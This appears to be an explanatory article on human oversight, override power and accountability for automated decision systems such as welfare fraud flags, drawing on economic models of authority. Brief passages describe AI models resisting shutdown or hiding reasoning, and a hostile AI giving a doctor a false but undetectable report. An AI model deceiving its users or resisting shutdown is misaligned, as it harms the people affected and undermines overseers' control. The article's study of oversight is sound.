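# Human override and accountability in automated decisions

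## Background: automated decisions and the people who check them

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a case or gives a person information or advice for making it. Public bodies and companies use such systems to assess benefit claims, support medical diagnoses, sort job applicants and approve credit. Some rely on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past cases, while others apply rules written in advance. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) counts both kinds in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). For decisions with serious consequences, organisations usually keep a person in the process who can override the machine, meaning replace, block or reverse its output. When such a decision goes wrong, somebody may have to explain it, pay for it or take the blame, and that may not be the person who could have overridden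 the machine.

### A benefits officer and a fraud flag

In a government benefits agency, for example, an automated system may flag a claim as possible fraud, and an officer must then decide whether to stop the payment. Paying a fraudulent claim loses public money, but stopping an honest one may leave the claimant unable to pay rent. The officer is the reviewer, the person whose job is to check the system's output before or after it takes effect. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and the developer is whoever built it.

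The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a similar system. New claimants of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first regular payment. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool, a machine learning model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. The barristers' magazine *Counsel* reports that requests scoring above a threshold go to DWP staff for review. An employee looks at the available information and approves or declines the advance. The claimant can appeal against a refusal or apply again. DWP lists no outside company as involved, so it is both the developer and the deployer.

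Unlike the officer in the example, DWP's staff see no risk rating and are not told that the model picked the case. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group to guard against bias. Employees who do not know that the model chose a case can hardly defer to the model, although receiving a case for review is already a hint. Most of the difficulties arise because the officer in the example does see the flag.

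More such systems are on the way. The National Audit Office, in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), counted one machine learning model in use at DWP and four more in development and testing. IBTimes UK reported in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) that in November 2026 the department was testing a model that picks existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. In the United States, Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought software that flags possible problems in food-assistance cases. Blake cautions in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that payment errors in that programme include underpayments as well as overpayments, and that most are unintentional.

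### Predictions, recommendations and rules

"Possible fraud" could be a piece of information, a piece of advice or something close to an order. The economist Alex Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates four settings, running from the least reliance on an algorithm to the most. In the officer's case they look like this:

1. **No algorithm.** The officer reads the claim and decides.
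2. **Prediction only.** The screen shows an estimate, say a 60 per cent chance of fraud, and nothing about what to do.
3. **Prediction and recommendation.** The screen shows the estimate and the advice "stop payment". The officer may decline to follow it.
4. **Rule.** The software stops every payment above a set score, and no officer decides anything.

People often call all of this "the algorithm". The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in the US Congress that Albright cites, covers any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making", which includes the second through fourth settings. Albright, who studies bail judges, argues that the step from prediction to recommendation deserves separate attention. A prediction estimates a fact or a risk, and a recommendation adds a judgement about what to do at each level of risk. Many recommendations are compatible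 with the same prediction.

Let *p* be the probability that the claim is fraudulent, *L* the harm of paying a fraudulent claim and *H* the harm of stopping an honest one. The expected harm is *pL* if the agency pays and (1 − *p*)*H* if it stops payment, so stopping is better when *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *L*). An agency that thinks the two harms are equal should stop payment above 50 per cent, while one that thinks stopping an honest claim is four times worse should wait until 80 per cent. At a predicted probability of 60 per cent, the first agency would recommend stopping and the second would recommend paying. Data on past fraud cannot settle which agency has weighed the harms correctly.

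Private firms face the same choice. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, gives the example of a lender whose algorithm predicts default. The lender may recommend refusing applicants whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, but let an employee make the final decision.

Somebody chose the score at which a flag appears. That choice is a value judgement made before the officer looks at the screen, and a flag shown on its own hides it. If the agency then instructs staff to stop flagged payments unless they find a reason not to, the flag works as a recommendation, even if the agency describes it as information.

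### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Another common set of terms describes the person's role in the machine's action. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report on armed robots, set out the best-known version. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon uses force only on a human command. With a human *on* the loop, it can act by itself, but an operator watches and can override it. With a human *out of* the loop, it acts with no human input. The terms have since spread well beyond weapons. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) defines them generally as direct human involvement in a process, human oversight of an otherwise automated process, and human absence from the process.

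With the benefits officer in the loop, the payment continues until the officer approves the stop, whereas with the officer on the loop, it stops unless the officer steps in. If the officer does nothing, perhaps because they are off sick or have two hundred other files, the payment continues under the first arrangement and stops under the second. With the officer out of the loop, the payment stops whether or not the officer is paying attention.

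One system can also combine these positions. DWP describes human decision as the "ultimate safeguard" on its advances model, and a person does decide flagged requests. But DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment with the same title as the public record, compares flagged requests with others that DWP approves automatically, with nobody in the loop. The flag also has an effect before anyone reviews it, since flagged requests that staff later approved took a median of one day longer to pay.

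An older scale has ten positions, compared with the three that the loop terms give. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew it up while studying remotely operated underwater vehicles and published it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Their original table ran to three pages, but later writers usually reproduce a short version, such as the one in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011). The table below paraphrases that version and adds the officer.

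| Level | What the computer does | The officer's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | The officer reads the claim unaided |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen lists every action the law allows |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists "pay", "ask for documents" and "stop" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows "stop payment" |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | The payment stops when the officer clicks "approve" |
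| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The payment stops at midnight unless the officer objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The officer finds a notice the next morning |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The officer learns of the stop only by looking up the claim |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | The officer hears about some stops and not others |
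| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person | The officer has no part in the matter |

The officer is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 are harder to place because the scale doesn't specify whether the officer can restart a stopped payment. It is also unclear where Albright's second setting fits on the scale, because the officer sees only a probability of fraud, with no options to choose from.

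According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book by Sheridan, the scale was a reply to the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and its inventors never meant it as a guide to design. Johnson and colleagues point out that the 1978 table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", whereas later researchers applied it to whole systems of people and machines. They also doubt that machine power always increases from one level to the next. If the software filters the options at level 3 and the officer has no other way of learning what it left out, the software may already have made the choice that matters. Shneiderman (2020) objects to using a single scale, arguing that automation and human control are two separate dimensions and that a good design can have a great deal of both.

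### Overriding a decision and answering for it

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) describes intervention as overriding, suspending or disregarding an automated output. It separately lists a "stop-the-line" authority to pause or halt the entire system. An officer who releases a flagged payment overrides one output, but switching off the model after repeated false alarms requires the stop-the-line authority, and probably a more senior person. An officer who sees only flagged claims also can't catch fraudulent claims that the model missed.

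Override is a power over the decision. The remaining terms concern what happens afterwards, and everyday speech mixes them freely.

A person is *responsible* for an outcome when their connection to it makes it right to ask them to answer for it. The officer who stopped the payment is responsible in this sense for the claimant's missed rent, and perhaps the manager who allowed two minutes for each file is too.

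*Accountability* is narrower, because it requires someone to question the actor. The usual starting point is the work of Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship in which one party, the actor, must explain and defend what they did to another, the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and consequences may follow. A forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office, a professional body or a parliament. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine or a disciplinary measure, or informal, such as bad publicity. Bovens insists that they must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only providing information.

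DWP's advances model has been through this process. After a hearing in December 2025, the department's most senior official wrote to the parliamentary committee that examines public spending. The letter, Schofield (2025), *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 high-risk requests that staff had rejected. The senior official answers to Parliament, while the staff who rejected the requests answer to their managers and did not appear before the committee.

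A forum's right to ask does not guarantee a full answer. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, and what share of those referrals proved correct. The reply, *Social Security Benefits* (UK Parliament, 2026), gave no referral figures and stated that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". Presumably the department does not count sending a request to staff for review as an investigation.

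Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency and control. DWP's public record of its model is a form of transparency that helps a forum ask questions, but publishing it does not make DWP answer to that forum. Control includes orders and rules set in advance, whereas accountability mostly concerns what somebody has already done. A person who can override a decision has control over it, but may never have to justify how they used that control.

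*Liability* is a legal duty to bear the cost or penalty for a harm. It often falls on an organisation. Bovens notes that most Western countries accept that organisations can be liable in civil, administrative and even criminal law, though many exempt public bodies from criminal liability. *Blame* is the judgement, by people or institutions, that someone is at fault. It needs no legal basis and may be mistaken.

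Suppose the officer stops the payment, the flag proves wrong and the claimant falls behind on the rent. The agency has to repay the money regardless of fault, so it is liable even though no one has blamed it. The minister is accountable for the error and explains it to parliament, although no minister saw the claim or could have released the payment. A newspaper names the officer, and its readers blame the officer, who had two minutes to decide and no access to the data behind the flag. The analyst who set the threshold so low that thousands of honest claims crossed it carries much of the responsibility, but no committee calls the analyst to explain. A night supervisor had the power to release the payment and did not use it, but no one asks the supervisor why.

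If the officer checked every document and a faulty bank record caused the mistake, it is still right to ask the officer for an explanation. A good explanation should clear the officer of blame, while leaving the officer responsible for the decision.

The officer's position raises three questions. The first is who can overrule the machine. The name on the decision letter does not settle this, because the power to overrule depends on knowledge and time as well as permission. The second is whether the machine amplifies that person's judgement or the officer merely passes on a decision the software has already made. *Humans in the Loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) suggests looking at the options, data and time the person gets. The third is who answers for the result. The EDPS warns deployers against adding a human to the process to deflect accountability, which is tempting when the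 officer's name is on every letter and the analyst's is on none.

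## Where the power to override sits

### Formal and real authority

The benefits officer has a recognised right to release a flagged payment but may not control what happens to it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) called the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. In one of their examples, shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

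In their model, a principal has the right to decide and an agent proposes a project. Each can spend effort on finding out what the possible projects are worth. A principal who has found out picks her own favourite, overruling the agent if necessary. A principal who has not found out accepts the proposal, because some of the alternatives are bad enough that choosing blind would be worse. The agent then has real authority without any formal authority. The principal's expected payoff is

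*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the value of her favourite project, *E* is the probability that she becomes informed, *e* is the same probability for the agent, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of her investigation. The remaining term, *α*, measures how far the two sides' aims agree. It is the share of *B* that she can expect from the agent's favourite project.

The officer can stand in for the principal and the fraud software for the agent, with one adjustment. In the model, an uninformed agent proposes nothing, but the software scores every claim, however poor the data. So *e* is 1, and the software's mistakes lower *α* rather than *e*. The value of *α* also falls if the people who set up the software weigh the harms differently from the officer.

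Suppose the officer has 200 flagged files and two minutes for each, or 400 minutes in total. If a proper check takes half an hour, the officer can check only 13 files. *E* is then 13/200, or 6.5 per cent, and the software decides the other 187 cases even though the officer signs all 200. An officer who knows nothing about a file except the flag, and has found that flags are usually right, may do better by following the flag than by guessing, so following it need not be a sign of laziness or automation bias.

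According to Aghion and Tirole, real authority shifts to the subordinate when superiors are overloaded, when decisions are urgent, or when several superiors must all agree before anyone intervenes. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies their distinction between formal and real authority to AI, and adds that a system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even while managers keep formal sign-off. The economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans have modelled the separate question of whether a person or an AI should hold the formal authority in the first place.

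### What makes an override usable

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view of their own. In *Human rights in the loop*, Tom Crick (2026) adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. In practice, the reviewer needs to know that overriding is allowed, see the relevant evidence, and have time, a working way to change the result, and protection from punishment for using it.

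Permission to override can be unclear. If the agency tells officers to stop flagged payments unless there is a reason not to, an officer who doubts a flag may not know whether that doubt counts as a reason. One officer releases the payment and another waits for proof that the recipient is honest, so the same permission leads to different decisions.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) separate the use of evidence into three steps. The information has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it and then interpret it correctly. Suppose the software flagged a claimant because of a large deposit. The first step fails if the officer can't open the bank record, the second if the record sits behind a tab that nobody opens, and the third if the officer sees the deposit but mistakes a repaid loan for undeclared income. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026),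 a paper about research teams, adds that the person approving must be able to ask for further checks. For the officer, that would mean being able to request a letter from the claimant's bank.

That letter may take a week, so the officer needs more than time to read the file. If the payment is set to stop at midnight, half an hour of careful reading won't prevent it. The time needed also depends on the question. The EDPS observes that confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. Likewise, the officer can check a date of birth quickly but needs longer to judge whether a claimant meant to deceive.

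The means of override can fail in mundane ways. The officer may release the payment, but the overnight run may flag the same claim and stop the payment again. Or agreeing with the flag may take one click, while releasing the payment takes a written justification and a manager's countersignature. Gaube and colleagues count this kind of effort as part of whether an intervention is feasible.

Fear of consequences can keep officers from overriding a system even when they have the authority to do so. An officer who releases a payment that turns out to be fraudulent has their name on the release, while a complaint about stopping an honest claim may arrive weeks later or not at all. Poland's job centres used a profiling algorithm to sort job seekers between 2014 and 2019. According to the EDPS, advisers had the authority to override the algorithm's category, but some local managers discouraged or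 prohibited it because they feared scrutiny from above.

An officer who meets all five conditions may still have the wrong aim. The EDPS, following work by Sterz and colleagues, also requires "fitting intentions", a commitment to reducing risks to the people affected. For example, an officer whose bonus depends on the number of payments stopped has a reason not to release one, even with the power to do so.

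### The EDPS list of wrong assumptions

In its 2025 report, the EDPS lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers wrong or unsafe. The first two concern the technology, the next seven how people and systems interact, and the last three how people behave.

| Assumption | Case against it |
| --- | --- |
| Systems will operate in the conditions their designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
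| Systems will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions, including heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool's rating of reoffending risk |
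| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to alter the algorithm that standardised England's 2020 exam grades |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic system that pushed the nose down |
| Operators have suitable means to override | Polish job-centre advisers lacked time, training and clear guidelines |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
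| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | Many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge IBM Watson's cancer treatment advice |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in reading a partner-violence risk score |
| Operators are able to do the task | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show before a fatal crash in 2018 |
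| Operators have fitting intentions | Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme worked to targets that put the volume of debt notices above accuracy |

Most entries rest on one case, so the list shows that each assumption can fail but not how often. Some of the cases also fit their assumption loosely. The exam advisers, for example, lacked the power to change the algorithm and were not reviewing individual pupils' grades, so the override at issue is a different kind from the benefits officer's. The EDPS concludes that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, deployers should treat the system as if it were acting on its own and design the oversight accordingly.

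### From the design team to the claimant

The officer is only one of the people who can change what happens to a claim. Before claims reach the office, somebody chooses what the software should predict and which data it should learn from. "Fraud" could mean a court conviction, an investigator's finding or any overpayment above a certain sum. A claimant who made an honest mistake on a form would count as fraud under the last definition but probably not under the first. The officer can release that claimant's payment but can't change the definition, so the software also flags the next claimant who makes the same mistake.

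Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that automation moves discretion upstream, to the design, development or purchase of the system, rather than removing it. Their example is a hiring tool that Amazon built, ostensibly to reduce gender bias, and trained on its own historically biased hiring data. The tool replaced managers' biased decisions about individual applicants with a single design decision that had the same bias. The incentive problems move upstream as well. A designer or buyer may put too much effort into preventing the errors that people are likely to notice and blame on them, and too little into preventing the rest. At the benefits agency, a newspaper story about a fraudster living well on public money might lead managers to demand a stricter model, while the honest claimants that model stops get no coverage.

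The Amazon case illustrates the argument but does not show how much discretion moves in general. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) qualifies the argument, finding that in city government human judgement returns when staff interpret outputs, supervise the process or handle exceptions. There are also good reasons to move discretion upstream. Ben Green explains in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that front-line discretion lets officials respond to individual circumstances but also allows biased or arbitrary treatment, and that agencies often adopt algorithms to make decisions more consistent. However, moving discretion upstream reduces flexibility. In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) points out that a front-line official could soften a written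 rule in a single case, whereas softening a coded rule means redesigning the system.

The person who sets the threshold has less scope than the designer but can still change thousands of outcomes at once. Suppose the model flags any claim with at least a 50 per cent predicted chance of fraud, and the agency's fifty officers have 200 flagged files each, for a total of 10,000. Of these claims, 7,500 score below 80 per cent, with an average of 65 per cent, and the other 2,500 average 90 per cent. If the predictions are accurate, 2,875 of the 10,000 claims are honest. If each officer checks 13 files picked at random, each will find about four honest claims, and the office will override a little under 200 flags in total. An analyst who raises the threshold to 80 per cent releases 7,500 payments before anyone opens a file.

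The analyst's change is also much less precise than the officers' overrides, which go almost entirely to honest claimants. The change frees 2,625 honest claims but also pays 4,875 fraudulent ones. An agency would still benefit from it if it considered stopping an honest claim four times as bad as paying a fraudulent one, but not if it considered the two equally bad. If the agency wants more overrides by officers, it has to give them more time, and the supervisor makes that decision.

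Supervisors can usually release a payment that an officer has referred to them, but they probably influence more cases by setting how many files each officer handles. Halving that number doubles the share an officer can check properly.

An auditor reviews many decisions together after they are made, which can reveal errors that no single file shows. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a system with a 10 per cent overall error rate that is right 97 per cent of the time for one group and 65 per cent for another. An officer looking at one claimant from the second group could not distinguish that flag from any other. But the auditor may only have the power to recommend a change, and then depends on a manager to make it.

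The claimant can appeal, but only after the decision and only if they know enough to contest it. Crick argues that notice, reasons, challenge and redress belong in the same system as monitoring and technical intervention. Appeals also catch only the errors that hurt claimants, since nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received. But Dedyaev considers an effective appeal procedure the only built-in way of reversing a welfare system's drift towards control, because it forces the agency to bear some of the consequences of its own mistakes. Other routes, such as lawsuits and legislation, are slower. A single administrative decision started Michigan's MiDAS system, which falsely accused tens of thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

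### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide this power into three layers of oversight. In *real-time* oversight, a person monitors the system and can halt, modify or override single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. *Systemic* oversight changes the system or the work around it. For example, a designer might notice that a model's performance is drifting and retrain it. *Compliance* oversight enforces regulations and contracts, as when patient reports lead a hospital's compliance officer to order retraining.

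The benefits officer works in the real-time layer. The analyst who moves the threshold works in the systemic layer, and an auditor who checks the agency against its legal duties works in the compliance layer. The layers describe roles, so one person can fill several, and people in different layers can pass cases to one another. An officer who notices that ten flags in a row rest on the same faulty bank record should be able to report the pattern to the analyst. Otherwise, the officer can only keep releasing payments one by one. Claimants fall outside the layers because they have no assigned oversight duty, although their complaints can inform the oversight.

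The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar, and its developers tried a template based on it in four areas: hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two official overseers might each leave oversight to the other. That is useful to know, but the exercise did not test whether organisations that use the template make fewer harmful decisions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so many deployers will have to draw up a similar division of roles anyway.

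### Approving each action or setting limits in advance

So far the officer has approved or released payments one at a time. The agency could instead set limits in advance and let the software act within them. It might cap automatic stops at 100 a day, forbid any stop longer than five days without a human decision, and exempt claimants already behind on rent.

One person can approve only so many decisions case by case. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the management term "span of control", the limit on how much one manager can supervise, and asks how many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) a person can oversee reliably without excessive fatigue. A reviewer who has to approve everything may also start approving without looking, whereas limits on what agents can do keep working when the reviewer is tired or absent.

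The Aghion and Tirole formula allows a rough comparison between more careful approval and tighter limits. More careful approval raises *E*, the chance that the officer is informed. Limits can raise *α*, since Aghion and Tirole mention restricting a subordinate's possible actions as one way to bring the two sides' aims closer. With *e* at 1, an extra percentage point of *E* adds (1 − *α*) per cent of *B*, and an extra percentage point of *α* adds (1 − *E*) per cent. If *E* is 6.5 per cent and *α* is 70 per cent, the gains are 0.3 and about 0.94 per cent of *B*. An overloaded office would therefore gain about three times as much from a point of better limits as from a point of better checking, before counting the money and effort either requires. The advantage of limits shrinks as officers get more time.

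Limits depend on somebody foreseeing what could go wrong. If a faulty bank record wrongly stops 90 payments a day, a cap of 100 won't catch it, but an officer who reads the files might. Most organisations will probably need both methods, with individual approval for actions that are rare or hard to undo. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, treats decision authority as a continuum and asks organisations to define when they may delegate it and when a person must approve. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an AI's authority continuously as evidence about it accumulates. At the benefits agency, this could mean raising the daily cap after a month of accurate flags and lowering it after a run of successful appeals. The people who write the adjustment rule would then hold much of the real authority.

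Approvals and limits both depend on the system stopping when someone tells it to. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that bars its in-house AI models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. The draft is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. An operator could stop a model that follows the code, and access to the model's reasoning could help the operator judge when to do so. The operator's employer would still have to give them the time and permission to intervene.

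## Who should have the last word: an economic model

An agency that installs fraud software must choose who decides when the officer and the software disagree. The agency could choose whichever is right more often, but its choice also affects how hard the officer works, as Athey, Bryan and Gans showed in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They adapted Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority to a person and an AI working on the same task.

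### The players and their payoffs

The principal is now the agency, which gives formal authority to either the officer or the AI. Several actions are possible on each claim. One is best for the agency and is worth *B* to it. Another is the officer's favourite, perhaps because it takes less time or because the officer is more lenient than the agency, and is worth *b* to the officer. The agency gets *αB* from the officer's favourite, and the officer gets *βb* from the agency's. *α* and *β* lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far the two sides' aims agree. A neutral action, such as leaving the claim as it stands, is worth nothing to either side. The remaining actions are, as before, too harmful to choose without information.

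At first nobody knows which action is which. The AI finds out with probability *E*, which everyone knows. The officer finds out with probability *e*, which depends on effort and costs the officer *g*(*e*). (In the earlier Aghion and Tirole example the letters were the other way round, with *E* for the officer and *e* for the software.) Events then run in this order:

1. The agency gives authority to the officer or to the AI.
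2. The officer chooses how much effort to make.
3. Whichever of the two lacks authority reports what it has found, in a form the other can verify.
4. The one with authority chooses an action.

An officer with authority who knows the options picks their own favourite, and one who doesn't accepts the AI's suggestion if there is one. The expected payoffs are:

- Agency: *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*
- Officer: *eb* + (1 − *e*)*Eβb* − *g*(*e*)

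An AI with authority picks the agency's favourite whenever it has found it, so the officer's knowledge counts only when the AI has found nothing:

- Agency: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*
- Officer: *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*)

The officer increases effort until its marginal cost, *g*′(*e*), equals its marginal benefit to the officer. That benefit is (1 − *Eβ*)*b* if the officer decides and (1 − *E*)*b* if the AI decides. Since *β* is at most 1, the officer tries at least as hard with authority as without it.

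When the AI decides, the officer's effort benefits them only if the AI fails. When the officer has authority, their effort also benefits them if the AI succeeds, because it gets them their own favourite option instead of the agency's. An officer who likes both options equally (*β* = 1) would work just as hard either way. So authority motivates only people who want something different from what the AI would choose, and that difference can also make their overrides harmful to the agency.

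### When the answer flips

Suppose effort costs *e*²/2, so its marginal cost is *e*. Let *B* and *b* be 1, and *E* and *β* be 0.5. The officer's effort is then 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 with authority and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 without it.

| | Officer decides | AI decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officer's effort | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Agency's payoff if *α* = 0.9 | 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.725 |
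| Agency's payoff if *α* = 0.6 | 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.575 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65 |

The agency should leave the decision with a well-aligned officer and take it away from a poorly aligned one. Giving the officer authority raises the officer's effort by 0.25, which helps in the half of cases where the AI fails. At *α* = 0.9 that is worth 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.1125. But the officer also overrides the AI whenever both have identified the options. This happens in 37.5 per cent of cases and loses the agency 0.1 each time, or 0.0375 on average. At *α* = 0.6 the extra effort is worth only 0.075, and the agency loses 0.15 from overrides.

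For this cost function, the AI should decide whenever *α* is below (1 − *Eβ*)/(2 − *E* − *β*), which is 0.75 in the example. (The working paper also prints a shortcut that would favour the AI in every such case, but it has the ratio of the two efforts upside down.)

### Why a better AI can leave the agency worse off

With *α* at 0.9 and no AI, the officer's effort is 1 and the agency's payoff is 0.9. With an AI, if the officer decides, the payoff is *α* + *βE*(*E* − *α*), so the AI leaves the agency worse off until its success rate, *E*, passes 0.9. If the AI decides, improving it lowers the payoff until *E* reaches about 0.44, and the payoff returns to 0.9 only when *E* is about 0.89. Each improvement gives the officer a reason to try less, and when *E* is low, the agency loses more from the reduced effort than it gains from the better AI.

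These figures exaggerate the danger. With a cost of *e*²/2, an unaided officer always succeeds, so adding a weak AI can only make things worse. The general model rules out guaranteed success by assuming that the last bit of effort is infinitely costly. If the cost of effort doubles to *e*², an unaided officer succeeds half the time and the agency gets 0.45. Adding the AI with *E* = 0.5 raises that to 0.65 if the officer decides and about 0.61 if the AI does, and every further improvement in the AI helps. The threshold for *α* is still 0.75, because doubling the cost halves both efforts. The case for sometimes giving a person authority is therefore more robust than the case against better AI, which holds only if effort responds strongly to the AI's quality.

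### Four types of AI

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems by who should decide and by whether the principal wants the best AI it can get.

| Type | Who decides | What the principal wants | When it fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement | The AI | The best AI available | The AI is close to perfect and unbiased |
| Unreliable | The AI | A lower success rate than is technically possible | Staff are poorly aligned, but their effort still matters and responds strongly |
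| Augmentation | The human | A better, less biased AI | Staff are well aligned and their effort barely responds to the AI |
| Antagonistic | The human | An AI biased towards choices the human dislikes | Staff are well aligned, but their effort drops sharply when the AI is good |

The antagonistic type of AI makes suggestions the officer would hate, so the officer works harder to avoid having to accept them. In the example with *α* = 0.9 and the officer in charge, making the suggestion worthless to the officer raises effort from 0.75 to 1 and the agency's payoff from 0.80 to 0.90. With the doubled effort cost, this helps the agency only if the biased suggestion is still worth more than 0.8 to it.

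Athey gives a more natural example in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020). A firm trains an unbiased AI to rank job applicants but leaves the decision to biased managers. The managers may then read every application closely, looking for grounds to hire someone who resembles them, so the firm gets their effort along with their bias. Letting the AI overrule them would remove the bias, but also their motivation to make that effort.

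The model includes payoffs only for the principal and the human. A benefits agency that made its software worse to keep officers alert would harm claimants, whom the model leaves out.

### When the person's effort doesn't help

In the model, an officer who investigates either learns the truth or learns nothing, and never overrides the AI by mistake. If real officers make many false overrides, encouraging them to use their own judgement could lower the quality of decisions. Collins (2024) raises this objection in *Human-AI collaboration*, in response to an experiment in which, by his reading of the results, recruiters helped by an 85 per cent accurate AI got only about 74 per cent of decisions right. He would take recruiters off simple prediction tasks rather than find ways to keep them attentive.

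Authority can also vary from case to case. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran a fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy they found automates the confident cases and gives people the rest, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automation. This suggests the agency should ask which claims need an officer before it asks who should decide in general.

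### Hidden aims and mistaken beliefs

Athey and colleagues also assume that each side can verify what the other reports, and that the AI serves the principal. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) drops both assumptions. In its example, a risky treatment works for 40 per cent of patients, and an AI reports how the need for it relates to a new attribute, which splits patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. Suppose everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does. A hostile AI can report that two-thirds of the larger group need it and nobody in the smaller group does, which fits the known average of 40 per cent. A doctor who trusts the report then treats the larger group and leaves the smaller group untreated.

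The doctor can't detect the lie but can limit how many patients it affects. If 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the AI sees only an attribute that singles out 1 per cent of them, it can cause at most that 1 per cent to be mistreated. This limit also prevents an honest AI from helping many patients.

The officer may also be wrong about *E*. Suppose the AI succeeds half the time but the officer believes it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. In the example with *α* = 0.9, effort falls from 0.75 to 0.55 if the officer has authority, and from 0.5 to 0.1 if the AI does. The agency loses 0.08 in the first case and 0.18 in the second, so overconfidence in the AI does less damage when the officer has the last word.

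Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find that overestimating an AI can make a larger system perform worse than a smaller one, while underestimating it only slows the gains. When people's beliefs about the AI are accurate, a larger AI always improves joint performance in their model, which seems to contradict Athey and colleagues. The results differ because Qi and Wang's workers spend the effort they save on additional projects, whereas in the Athey model the principal loses it. A benefits office with a backlog is probably closer to Qi and Wang's case, if officers spend the time they save on other claims.

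### An officer who fears being wrong alone

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this fear as a personal penalty for mistakes made against the machine's recommendation. If the agency and the officer consider the two possible errors equally bad, both want to stop payment only when the probability of fraud, given all the evidence, is above 50 per cent. If the penalty makes paying a fraudulent claim against the software's advice twice as bad for the officer, the officer's cut-off falls to about 33 per cent when the software advises stopping payment. The officer then stops claims between 33 and 50 per cent that both the officer and the agency would rather pay if there were no penalty.

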